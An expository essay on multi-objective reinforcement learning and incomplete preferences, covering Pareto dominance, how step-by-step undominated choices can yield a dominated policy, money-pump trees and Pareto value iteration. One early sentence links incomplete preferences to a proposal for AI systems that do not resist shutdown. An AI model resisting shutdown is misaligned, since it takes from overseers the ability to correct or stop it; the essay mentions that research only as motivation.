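# When Undominated Choices at Each Step Produce a Dominated Policy

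## Vector rewards, Pareto dominance and preferences with gaps

Multi-objective sequential decision-making is the study of agents that act over several steps and pursue more than one goal. For example, the operator of a water reservoir wants to generate electricity, supply the farms downstream and avoid floods, but releasing water may help with one of these aims and hurt another. Often nobody can say how much flood risk a megawatt-hour is worth. If the operator could, they could combine the aims into a single number and use ordinary optimization.

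Two fields study how an agent should act over time without such an exchange rate, using different terms for much the same structure. In computer science, the field is multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards given as lists of numbers. Philosophers and economists study the problem as one of incomplete preferences, and they argue over "money pumps", runs of individually acceptable trades that leave an agent worse off than it began. The argument matters for a proposal to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off, because the proposal relies on incomplete preferences.

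### Policies and their value vectors

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reward. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward is a vector with one entry per objective, so (2, −1) might stand for two units of power and one unit of flood damage. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as the crucial difference from the ordinary model.

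A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Following a policy π produces a stream of reward vectors **r**₀, **r**₁, **r**₂ and so on. The discounted return is their sum, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of (1, 0) followed by a reward of (0, 2) gives a return of (1, 1.8). Chance can enter through the environment or through the policy, so the return may differ from run to run. The value vector of the policy is the expected return:

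$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

A task that ends after a fixed number of steps needs no discounting, so γ can equal 1. The value vector is then the expected total reward on each objective.

### Pareto dominance

One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For example, (5, 3) dominates (4, 3), and (3, 3) dominates (2, 2), but neither (5, 1) nor (3, 3) dominates the other. Any two policies can be compared from a given starting point when there is only one objective, but value vectors with two or more objectives only partially order them.

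Without an exchange rate between objectives, an agent can rank two different reward vectors only when one dominates the other. Any utility function that rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse must rank a dominating vector above the vector it dominates, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent can therefore discard dominated policies. The ranking of (5, 1) and (3, 3) depends on the exchange rate. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two objectives give (5, 1) a score of 3.8 and (3, 3) a score of 3. Swapping the weights lowers the score of (5, 1) to 2.2 and leaves (3, 3) at 3.

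Some researchers doubt that vector rewards are necessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximizing the cumulative sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting a vector to a single number can be impossible at the time of planning, too difficult, or not worth the trouble. One of their examples is a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. They concede that a planner could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices, but people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

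The Pareto front at a given state is the set of value vectors, among those of all policies available from that state, that no other vector in the group dominates. If the vectors are (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2), the front is {(5, 1), (3, 3)}, because (3, 3) dominates (2, 2). Hayes and colleagues define the front as a set of policies, whereas *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls those policies the Pareto set and uses "front" for their vectors. Below, "Pareto front" means the vectors.

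Whether a choice is undominated depends on what it is compared with. A policy is undominated if no other policy from the starting state has a value vector that dominates its own. A continuation is a policy for the rest of the episode from the agent's current state, and it is compared only with other continuations from that state. Suppose the agent reaches a state where the only continuations are worth (2, 2) and (5, 1). The continuation worth (2, 2) is undominated, but it belongs to a dominated policy if the agent has collected no rewards so far and could have followed a policy worth (3, 3) from the start.

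The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so an action can lead to several value vectors. Its Q-set is the set of undominated value vectors attainable after taking it. An action is undominated if at least one vector in its Q-set is not dominated by any vector in the other actions' Q-sets. For example, if one action has the Q-set {(4, 1)} and another has {(3, 0), (2, 5)}, both actions are undominated. The second is undominated because (4, 1) does not dominate (2, 5), even though it dominates (3, 0).

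### Kinds of policy

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a nonstationary policy may also depend on the time or on what has happened so far. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a randomized policy fixes probabilities and draws the action from them.

An ordinary single-objective process of the discounted, never-ending kind always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so there the other kinds are dispensable. Vector rewards change this. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. There is one state, to which the agent always returns, and there are three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among deterministic stationary policies the agent can only repeat one action forever, and none of the three resulting policies dominates another. But it could also alternate between the first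 two actions. That policy is worth 3/(1 − γ²) on the first objective and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second, against 1/(1 − γ) on both for repeating (1, 1). Alternating wins on both objectives as soon as γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

| Policy | Value vector at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Always (3, 0) | (30, 0) |
| Always (0, 3) | (0, 30) |
| Always (1, 1) | (10, 10) |
| Alternate, starting with (3, 0) | (15.8, 14.2) |
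| Toss a fair coin once, then always (3, 0) or always (0, 3) | (15, 15) |

A search confined to deterministic stationary policies would have put (10, 10) on the front, where it does not belong.

The last row shows a mixture policy, which randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start and follows it throughout. Roijers and colleagues show that if the agent may randomize in this way, any other policy can be matched or dominated by a mixture of deterministic stationary policies. Randomizing is not acceptable in every application, since few patients, for example, would want a coin toss to decide their treatment.

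Dominance here compares expected vectors, which Hayes and colleagues describe as the more common practice in the field. The coin toss has an expected value of (15, 15), but each run ends with either (30, 0) or (0, 30). Someone who judged each realized outcome, and who needed a little of both objectives every time, could reasonably prefer the option that always gives (10, 10).

### Preferences with gaps

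Decision theorists usually start from a weak preference relation rather than from numbers. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it regards X as at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are incomplete if there is some pair in which it weakly prefers neither option to the other, and such a pair is called a preferential gap.

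Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, since in both cases the agent might pick either option. We can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives two examples in *The Shutdown Problem*. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will not care which they get. If one envelope gains a fourth bill, they will want that one. They were indifferent, and even the smallest improvement breaks indifference. The same person might also have no preference between a career as an accountant at one salary and a career as a clown at another. Adding a dollar to the accountant's salary will probably not create a preference, which shows that this is a gap.

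Thornley calls an improved version of an option a "sweetening" and a worsened version a "souring". He defines a gap as a lack of preference between two options that persists under at least one sweetening or souring. This agrees with the definition in terms of weak preference when preferences are transitive and the set of options is rich enough.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, lists several possible sources of gaps in an agent's preferences. Two goods may be good in ways that cannot be compared exactly, or the agent may have limited insight into its own preferences. The options may also be bets on events whose probabilities the agent cannot state precisely. Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent may have gaps at all. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Seamus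 Bradley agrees that preferences can be incomplete, and reads Adam Elga and Martin Peterson as denying it.

Pareto dominance gives this kind of incomplete preference relation. Suppose the agent weakly prefers one value vector to another when the first is at least as high on every objective. Strict preference is then dominance, and the agent is indifferent only between identical vectors. Every other pair is a gap. For example, the agent has no preference between (5, 1) and (2, 2). Improving (2, 2) to (3, 3) does not create one, because (3, 3) is still lower than (5, 1) on the first objective and higher on the second. More generally, if each of two vectors is higher than the other on some objective, the gap remains after any improvement to one that is too small to eliminate the other's advantage.

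Treating "no preference" as "equally good" and assigning both options the same utility can lead to a contradiction, as the same three vectors show. If (5, 1) had the same utility as both (2, 2) and (3, 3), then (2, 2) and (3, 3) would have equal utility, yet (3, 3) dominates (2, 2). John Wentworth and David Lorell make the argument with pizza in *Why Not Subagents?*. No utility function of this sort can represent a person who prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

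### Maximality

An agent with complete preferences can look for an option at least as good as all the rest. If its preferences have gaps, there may be no such option. Offered (5, 1) and (3, 3), for example, the agent considers neither at least as good as the other. It can instead use a weaker rule called maximality, which permits an option unless the agent strictly prefers an available alternative. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, describes maximality as the standard condition for agents with incomplete preferences. Applied to value vectors under Pareto dominance, it permits exactly the undominated ones. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise defines optimal policies as those whose value vectors are maximal elements of a partial order.

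Whether maximality permits an option depends on what else is on the menu. Seamus Bradley imagines someone who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari, and for whom adding 50 dollars of spending money to one does not make it preferable to the other. If the menu has both holidays, each with and without the money, this person may choose only a holiday with the money, because each plain holiday has a better version on the menu. If the menu has just the safari with money and the plain scuba holiday, the person may choose either, because the better version of the scuba holiday is no longer available.

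Maximality also doesn't determine which of several permitted options the agent will take. The agent might choose at random or by habit, so a single choice reveals little about its preferences. In the discussion of his essay, Petersen considers an agent choosing among A, a slightly better A+, and an unrelated B, with a gap between B and each of the others. If the agent takes B, we can't infer that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ when offered the same three options again.

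All this concerns a single choice from one menu. An agent following a policy chooses from many menus, and each action affects the options on the next menu. If the agent applied maximality once, at the start, to whole policies and then followed the one it picked, that policy would be undominated by definition. But the agent can instead apply the rule again in each state it reaches, comparing only the continuations still available. Is the resulting policy also maximal?

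## How undominated steps add up to a dominated policy

An agent can know all the value vectors exactly, apply maximality in every state it visits, and still follow a policy when another available policy is better on every objective.

Suppose that in each state the agent may pick any undominated action. In some decision problems, this rule permits a policy that is dominated by another policy from the starting state. The rule also permits undominated policies, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer them.

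The reverse implication does hold. If a policy is undominated from the start, so is its continuation from every state that it reaches with positive probability. Otherwise the agent could improve the whole policy by switching to a dominating continuation on reaching that state and leaving the rest unchanged. This need not hold for states that the policy never reaches, because what the agent would do there has no effect on the value vector from the start. A claim of dominance must therefore specify where the policy starts. In a single-objective process some policy is optimal from every state at once, but *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) points out that Pareto optimality from one starting distribution does not guarantee it from every state.

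### The souring tree

Suppose the agent may take (3,3) now, or move on and choose between (5,1) and (2,2). There are no other rewards, so the three deterministic policies have values (3,3), (5,1) and (2,2). The Pareto front at the start is {(3,3), (5,1)}.

At the first step, taking the reward now has the Q-set {(3,3)} and moving on has the Q-set {(5,1), (2,2)}. Since (3,3) does not dominate (5,1), moving on is an undominated action. At the second step, neither (5,1) nor (2,2) dominates the other, so the agent may choose (2,2). It then gets two units of each objective, when it could have had three of each by taking the reward at the first step.

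"Not worse than" is transitive only when preferences are complete, so an agent with complete preferences cannot make this mistake. Here (2,2) is not worse than (5,1), and (5,1) is not worse than (3,3), yet (2,2) is worse than (3,3). The agent could have seen this at the first step, but a single good vector was enough to justify moving to the second state, and nothing in that state shows which vector it was. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a grid where policies worth (4,1) and (1,4) share their first move, and tracking algorithms exist to deal with it.

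How often the agent ends up with a dominated outcome depends on how it picks among permitted actions. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it gets (2,2) in a quarter of its runs and averages (3.25, 2.25). If it had received (3,3) in those runs instead, it would have averaged (3.5, 2.5).

The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences uses trees of this shape. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls the pump "non-forcing" because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't require it.

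### The sweetening tree

If (3,3) and (2,2) swap places, the agent can keep (2,2) or move on and choose between (5,1) and (3,3). The Q-set is {(2,2)} for keeping and {(5,1), (3,3)} for moving on. Because (3,3) dominates (2,2), keeping is a dominated action. An agent that looks ahead will move on, and whichever vector it then takes is on the front.

Suppose instead that an agent judges one offer at a time and refuses any swap that is not a strict improvement. It holds (2,2), and a trader offers to swap this for (5,1) and later to swap (5,1) for (3,3). The agent turns down the first offer because (5,1) does not dominate (2,2), so it never gets the second and keeps (2,2) when it could have had (3,3). The same rule would have protected the agent in the souring tree, where it would have kept (3,3). A choice rule that avoids both losses must depend on more than the current holding and the current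 offer.

The loss in the sweetening tree comes from a lack of foresight, and complete preferences would not necessarily prevent it. An agent that weights the first objective at 0.1 and the second at 0.9 has complete preferences. It scores (2,2) at 2 and (5,1) at 1.4, so if it looks only one offer ahead, it also refuses (5,1) and misses (3,3), which it would score at 3. In the souring tree, by contrast, an agent with gaps in its preferences can survey the whole tree in advance and still choose (2,2) when it reaches that option.

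### The chance tree

Chance makes the problem harder. Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021), in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the agent starts with only one action available. A fair coin then leads either to a choice of (10,0) or (4,4), or to a choice of (0,10) or (4,4). There are four deterministic policies:

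| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Value vector of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | (0,10) | (5,5) |
| (10,0) | (4,4) | (7,2) |
| (4,4) | (0,10) | (2,7) |
| (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) |

After heads, neither (10,0) nor (4,4) dominates the other, and after tails the same is true of (0,10) and (4,4). So (4,4) is an undominated continuation whichever way the coin lands. But the policy of always taking (4,4) is worth (4,4), which is dominated by (5,5).

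An agent can end up with a dominated policy while aiming for a better one. Suppose a user has picked (5,5), and after the toss the agent looks for the option closest to it. As Roijers, Röpke and colleagues observe, the agent will then get (4,4) every time. The only way to achieve an average of (5,5) is to aim for (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails, though both are much further from (5,5) than (4,4) is.

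In the souring tree, the agent turned down (3,3) before it accepted (2,2), and an agent that remembered this could have refused (2,2). Such memory doesn't help in the chance tree, because the agent has turned nothing down before the toss. Neither choice of (4,4) is a mistake by itself. An agent that takes (4,4) only after heads has a policy worth (2,7), one that takes it only after tails has a policy worth (7,2), and both vectors are on the front. The policy is dominated because it takes (4,4) after both heads and tails, even though the agent makes only one of these choices in any one run.

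The right choice after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have done after tails and on how likely tails was. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, taking (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails is worth (9,1), which no longer dominates (4,4). Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, draw on earlier planning work by Bryce and colleagues to explain that an agent can choose correctly at one branch only by considering the options at all the other branches and the probability of reaching each one. Q-learning and similar methods lack this information because they choose using only estimates of how good each action is in each state. Telling the agent what rewards it has collected so far would not supply it, since in the chance tree the agent has collected nothing on either branch.

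### The weights behind each choice

Each of these choices makes sense under some weighting of the two objectives, but no single weighting justifies both. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, then in the souring tree (5,1) scores 4w + 1, (3,3) scores 3 and (2,2) scores 2. Moving on beats taking (3,3) only if 4w + 1 is more than 3, so w must be above 0.5. Choosing (2,2) over (5,1) makes sense only if 4w + 1 is less than 2, so w must be below 0.25. The agent moved on as if the first objective mattered more than the second, and then chose as if the second mattered more than three times as much as the first.

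In the chance tree the conflict is between branches. After heads, (4,4) beats (10,0) only if 10w is less than 4. After tails, (4,4) beats (0,10) only if 10(1 − w) is less than 4. The four policies compare as follows:

| Value vector of the policy | Weight needed after heads | Weight needed after tails | Weights that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5) | above 0.4 | below 0.6 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
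| (7,2) | above 0.4 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 |
| (2,7) | below 0.4 | below 0.6 | below 0.4 |
| (4,4) | below 0.4 | above 0.6 | none |

Changing the weights does not by itself make a policy dominated. An agent that used w = 0.9 after heads and w = 0.1 after tails would take (10,0) and (0,10), for an expected outcome of (5,5). A constant weight of 0.5 would also have produced these choices. A policy is dominated only if no constant set of weights fits all its choices together.

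If the agent may randomize, this test is exact. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the undominated policies are then exactly those that maximize a weighted score for some strictly positive weights. In the biased coin example, always taking (4,4) doesn't maximize the score for any such weights, whatever the coin's bias. With a 90% chance of heads, none of the other three deterministic policies dominates it, but a randomized policy does. That policy always takes (0,10) after tails, and after heads it takes (10,0) one time in ten and (4,4) otherwise, so it is worth (4.14, 4.24).

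### Why one set of positive weights is enough

An agent that uses the same strictly positive weights throughout, and looks ahead, always follows an undominated policy. The proof is short. Let **w** be the vector of weights, and let the agent score each reward vector by its weighted sum. As Roijers and colleagues note in their survey, a weighted sum distributes over addition, so the score of a policy's value vector equals the expected sum of the scores along the way:

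$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t}) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

The problem is now an ordinary one with a single reward. In such a problem, an agent that picks a best-scoring continuation in every state follows a policy π with the highest possible score from the start. Suppose some other policy π′ dominated π. Its value would be at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so

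$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_{i} w_{i}\,\bigl(V_{i}^{\pi'} - V_{i}^{\pi}\bigr) > 0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. But then π′ would score higher than π, which contradicts the choice of π. Hence no policy dominates π.

This is why agents that maximize a single reward avoid the problem. They too can have several permitted actions, but only when the actions' scores are exactly equal, so the choice between them doesn't affect the total.

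The weights must be strictly positive. An example from Qiu and colleagues includes two actions worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the two tie, and the agent may pick the dominated one.

The score must also be a weighted sum. With other formulas, adding up the scores of individual rewards can give a different result from scoring their total. Roijers and colleagues use a score that penalizes distance from an ideal point, here (3,3). The rewards (0,3) and (3,0) score −1.515 each, but they add up to the ideal point, which scores 0.

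Vamplew and colleagues show how such a score can lead to a dominated policy. In their example, which they call Space Traders, a ship must deliver cargo to another planet and return with the payment. The two objectives are the probability of completing the trip and the time it takes, counted as a negative number. The agent wants the quickest policy whose probability of success is above 0.88. This goal ranks any two policies, so there are no gaps. On the return leg the agent has three options:

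- an indirect route, which always succeeds and takes 10 units of time
- a direct route, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 7.9 units on average
- a teleporter, which succeeds with probability 0.85 and takes no time

If the agent applies its rule to this leg alone, it picks the direct route. It must then go out by the indirect route, which takes 12 units, because either of the riskier ways out would push the overall probability of success below 0.88. The resulting policy is worth (0.9, −19.9). Going out directly and returning indirectly is worth (0.9, −14.5), which is just as safe and 5.4 units quicker. The agent would have chosen this policy if it had applied the same rule to whole policies. So an agent with complete preferences can still choose a dominated policy if it applies them to one leg at a time and the score does not add up over steps.

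Fixed weights can rule out some undominated policies. In a single choice among (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), with no randomizing, all three options are undominated. But (4,4) scores 4 under any weights that sum to 1, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. An agent with fixed weights will therefore never choose (4,4), even if its user wants a balanced result. Fixed weights rule out the policy worth (0.9, −14.5) in Space Traders for the same reason.

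The guarantee that fixed weights keep choices consistent over time also depends on every objective being an expected sum. Kováčová and Rudloff (2018), in *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem*, study an investor who wants a high expected return and low risk, where risk is usually not an expected sum. They prove that for every undominated portfolio there are weights that make it optimal at each later time, but these weights may vary with the time and the state of the market. They explain that an investor who has already made good gains can put less weight on return from then on without departing from the original plan. An investor who kept the same weights at every date would typically contradict earlier decisions.

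### Certain and expected losses

The agent ends up with a dominated policy in both the souring tree and the chance tree, but it loses something different in each. In the souring tree, the loss is certain. Every run that ends in (2,2) could have ended in (3,3), so the agent loses one unit of each objective. The tree is called the souring tree because (2,2) is a souring of (3,3).

In the chance tree, an agent that takes (4,4) gives up (10,0) after heads or (0,10) after tails, and neither of these dominates (4,4). Always taking (4,4) yields one unit less per objective than the alternative's average of (5,5), but this loss shows up in the outcomes only when the agent faces the tree repeatedly. Over two runs, an agent that always takes (4,4) collects (8,8). An agent that takes (10,0) after heads and (0,10) after tails collects (10,10) if the coin lands once each way, which happens half the time,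 and otherwise (20,0) or (0,20). Over 100 runs, the second agent's total dominates the first's (400,400) with a probability of about 96%.

Whether the expected loss matters therefore depends on how often the agent will act and whether its user cares about totals. Vamplew and colleagues contrast a task whose results a user averages over many episodes with a medical treatment that each patient undergoes once. A patient who needs some of each objective could reasonably choose (4,4) both times.

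Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may ignore a loss of this kind. Under one principle, Negative Dominance, an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. An agent that followed this principle could not prefer the policy worth (5,5) to the one worth (4,4), because it has no preference between (4,4) and either of the first policy's possible outcomes, (10,0) and (0,10).

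In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reject the principle. They imagine a job offering a choice between a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, would presumably prefer the first package because it offers more of both on average. Yet the same person might have no preference between the first package and either result of the toss. This supports comparing policies by their expected vectors, but only for agents that value each objective linearly, and the patient who needs some of both objectives does not.

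Some losses also do not depend on averaging amounts. In another of their examples, a person has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary in either career does not change this. One gamble makes the person a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other makes them a poet with an extra dollar on heads and a lawyer with an extra dollar on tails. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the second gamble is better, because it offers the same chance of each career with a dollar more. If the person instead chooses after the coin has landed, they may become a lawyer on heads, because they don't prefer being a poet with an extra dollar, and a poet on tails, because they don't prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar. Together, these two permitted choices amount to the first gamble. Those who think the person may be neutral between the gambles reply that, however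 the coin lands, the person does not miss an outcome they would have preferred.

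## Computing all undominated policies backward from the end

A planner that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can find every undominated value vector without knowing the weights. The standard method works backward from the end of the task, as ordinary dynamic programming does, but stores a set of value vectors for each state and action instead of a single number.

### The set-valued Bellman equation

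With a single reward, the Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible next states. With vector rewards there is usually no single best continuation, so the equation has to carry all the undominated ones. Roijers and colleagues, in their paper on the chance tree, write it as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Prune}\!\left(\bigoplus_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

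Here R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward vector, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Worked from the inside out, the right-hand side amounts to four steps:

1. For each possible next state s′, pool the Q-sets of all the actions available there.
2. Multiply every vector in the pool by the probability of reaching s′.
3. Take the cross-sum of the pools, written ⊕. The cross-sum of two sets contains every sum of one vector from the first and one from the second. With more sets, each sum takes one vector from each.
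4. Prune the result by deleting every vector that another vector in the set dominates. Then discount the remaining vectors and add the immediate reward.

In the chance tree there is no discounting and no reward before the last choice. The pool after heads is {(10,0), (4,4)} and the pool after tails is {(0,10), (4,4)}. Each branch has probability one half, so step 2 turns these into {(5,0), (2,2)} and {(0,5), (2,2)}. The cross-sum has four members:

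| | (0,5) from tails | (2,2) from tails |
|---|---|---|
| **(5,0) from heads** | (5,5) | (7,2) |
| **(2,2) from heads** | (2,7) | (4,4) |

Pruning deletes (4,4) because (5,5) dominates it, leaving the Q-set {(5,5), (7,2), (2,7)}. The planner can make this comparison because it evaluates both branches together, before the coin lands.

In the souring tree, the planner keeps the vector (2,2) when pruning at the second state and removes it only at the first state, after adding (3,3) to the candidates.

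A task with a fixed number of steps needs one backward pass. For longer or endless tasks, the planner can start with the zero vector in every state and apply the equation repeatedly, extending the horizon by one step each time. D. J. White published this method, later named Pareto value iteration, in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). According to *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020), Daellenbach and De Kluyver had already extended backward recursion to vector costs in 1980, for networks without cycles, and White's version also handled cycles and chance.

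A planner that stops after a finite number of rounds may keep a dominated policy, however many rounds it runs. Ordinary value iteration doesn't have this drawback. Mandow and colleagues point out that one endless policy may dominate another even though neither dominates the other over the first n steps, for any n. This happens, for example, if the better policy does better on one objective but matches the other policy on the second objective only in the limit.

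### Why a planner can discard dominated continuations

Pruning relies on the fact that an undominated policy has no dominated continuation in any situation it can reach, because the agent could swap in a better one. If a policy π reaches some history h at step t with probability p > 0, and π′ differs only in replacing the continuation after h, worth **v**, with a dominating one worth **v**′, then

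$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} - \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \gamma^{t}\,p\,(\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v})$$

No entry on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so π′ dominates π. Any vector the planner could build from the worse continuation is therefore dominated, so the planner loses nothing by deleting that continuation early.

The argument also requires every dominated vector to be dominated by an undominated one. This always holds for finite sets but can fail for infinite ones, where a sequence of ever better vectors may have no best member. White ruled out such cases by assuming that the sets of actions and decision rules are compact.

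The converse of this theorem fails, as the chance tree showed, so the planner must prune again at every earlier state.

The swap requires the agent to remember that h occurred, because it must switch only after h. White considered policies that depend only on the current state and the time, and the theorem can fail for those policies. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. After heads it may collect (0,3) or (5,0), and after tails it collects nothing. Both rooms then lead to the same final state, where the agent takes (4,0) or (0,4).

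One policy collects (0,3) after heads and always finishes with (4,0). It yields (4,3) after heads and (4,0) after tails, so it is worth (4,1.5). Its continuation after heads is dominated, because collecting (5,0) and finishing with (0,4) would yield (5,4). An agent that remembers the coin can switch to that continuation after heads and still finish with (4,0) after tails, which is worth (4.5,2). An agent without memory has to make the same final choice after heads and tails. Its three other policies are worth (2.5,4), (6.5,0) and (0,5.5), and none of them dominates (4,1.5). So a policy can be undominated among policies without memory and still contain a dominated continuation.

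The gap went unnoticed in print for about four decades. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, traces it to a step in White's proof that assumes any combination of continuations, one for each next state, corresponds to an available policy. His counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which gives 64 policies that depend only on state and time. A full search of these found six undominated vectors. White's equations produced 13, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies attains. When Mifrani let the policies depend on all the states visited so far, there were 16,384 policies, and the search found the same 13 vectors as White's equations.

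The equations are therefore correct for agents that remember which states they have visited. Mifrani proves this in general and shows that memory is unnecessary in tasks with at most two decisions and in tasks without chance, where a policy can reach a given state at a given time by only one path. In tasks without chance, the equations also work for orderings other than Pareto dominance. The main conditions are that the ordering is transitive and still holds after adding the same vector to both sides or multiplying both by the same nonnegative number.

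Planners can use linear programming instead of working backward. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, recast a fixed-horizon task as a linear program with several objectives. The program's efficient solutions correspond to undominated policies, and the paper's algorithm lists all the deterministic ones. The R package described in *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* includes both this method and the corrected version of White's.

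### Stationary and nonstationary fronts

White's example of a single state with repeatable rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) shows how the equation covers nonstationary policies as well as stationary ones. At γ = 0.9, alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking (1,1), which is worth (10,10). Pareto value iteration detects this by its second round. After the first round, the set holds the three rewards. The second round adds each reward to 0.9 times each vector in that set, which gives nine candidates. Pruning deletes only (1.9,1.9), the value of taking (1,1) twice, because (3,2.7), the value of taking (3,0) and then (0,3), dominates it.

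The full front at γ = 0.9 is much larger than these examples suggest: it is the whole line segment from (30,0) to (0,30). Any policy that uses only (3,0) and (0,3) has entries that add up to 30, the highest total possible, and such policies can reach every split of that total. To get x on the first objective and 30 − x on the second, the agent takes (3,0) if x is at least 3 and (0,3) otherwise, subtracts what it got on the first objective from x, divides by 0.9 and repeats with the result as the new x. The front includes (15,15), so an agent that may vary its actions over time can match the coin toss between (30,0) and (0,30) without randomizing. A search over deterministic stationary policies would find only the two endpoints.

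Some users will accept that loss because a stationary policy always does the same thing in the same state, which makes it easier to predict. But a planner cannot find the best stationary policies just by running White's equation, because the equation can combine an action now with a different action in the same state later. *Computing Optimal Stationary Policies for Multi-objective Markov Decision Processes* (2007) presents an algorithm, CON-MODP, that looks for policies that have become inconsistent in the state it is updating and evaluates them separately. Wiering and de Jong prove that it converges to the set of undominated deterministic stationary policies for discounted tasks without chance. In White's example, that set includes the policy worth (10,10). Wakuta (1995) used a stricter test, looking for stationary policies that stay optimal when compared with all policies, including randomized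 ones and ones with memory. Always taking (1,1) fails that test at γ = 0.9.

In White's example, stationary policies can reach every point on the line from (0,30) to (30,0) if they can randomize. Taking (3,0) with probability q at every step and (0,3) otherwise gives an expected total of (30q, 30 − 30q). Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the value vectors of randomized stationary policies always form a convex set.

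An agent may nevertheless have trouble reaching the undominated ones by gradual improvement. With a single reward, a suboptimal policy always has some state where changing the action helps, and the change makes no other state worse. Lu and colleagues show that this fails for vectors. In their example there are two states, and whatever the agent does, it stays where it is with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.5. The rewards are:

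| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | (1,5) | (5,1) |
| State 1 | (10,1) | (5,2) |

Suppose the agent picks each action half the time in both states. Starting from state 0, this policy is worth (8.25, 5.25). Changing the probabilities in either state alone raises one objective and lowers the other. But if the agent takes the first action 60% of the time in state 0 and 90% of the time in state 1, the value rises to (8.65, 5.65).

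The improvement is possible because the objectives trade off at different rates in the two states. In state 0 the agent gives up one unit of the first objective for each unit of the second, while in state 1 it gives up five. It therefore gains by collecting more of the second objective in state 0 and more of the first in state 1. The chance tree has the same structure, where an agent that always takes (4,4) has to change its choice on both branches to reach a policy that dominates its own.

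For an agent that starts in state 1, the joint change raises the first objective from 12.75 to 15.55 but lowers the second from 3.75 to 3.35. Lu and colleagues find that at this discount factor no small adjustment improves both objectives from both starting states, though such adjustments exist at discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9. White's equation avoids the problem of single-state changes by storing whole sets and trying every combination of continuations.

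### How fast the sets grow

Trying every combination takes a lot of computation. If an action can lead to five states and each has ten undominated vectors, the cross-sum has 100,000 candidates before pruning, and the vectors left after pruning become inputs to the next cross-sum.

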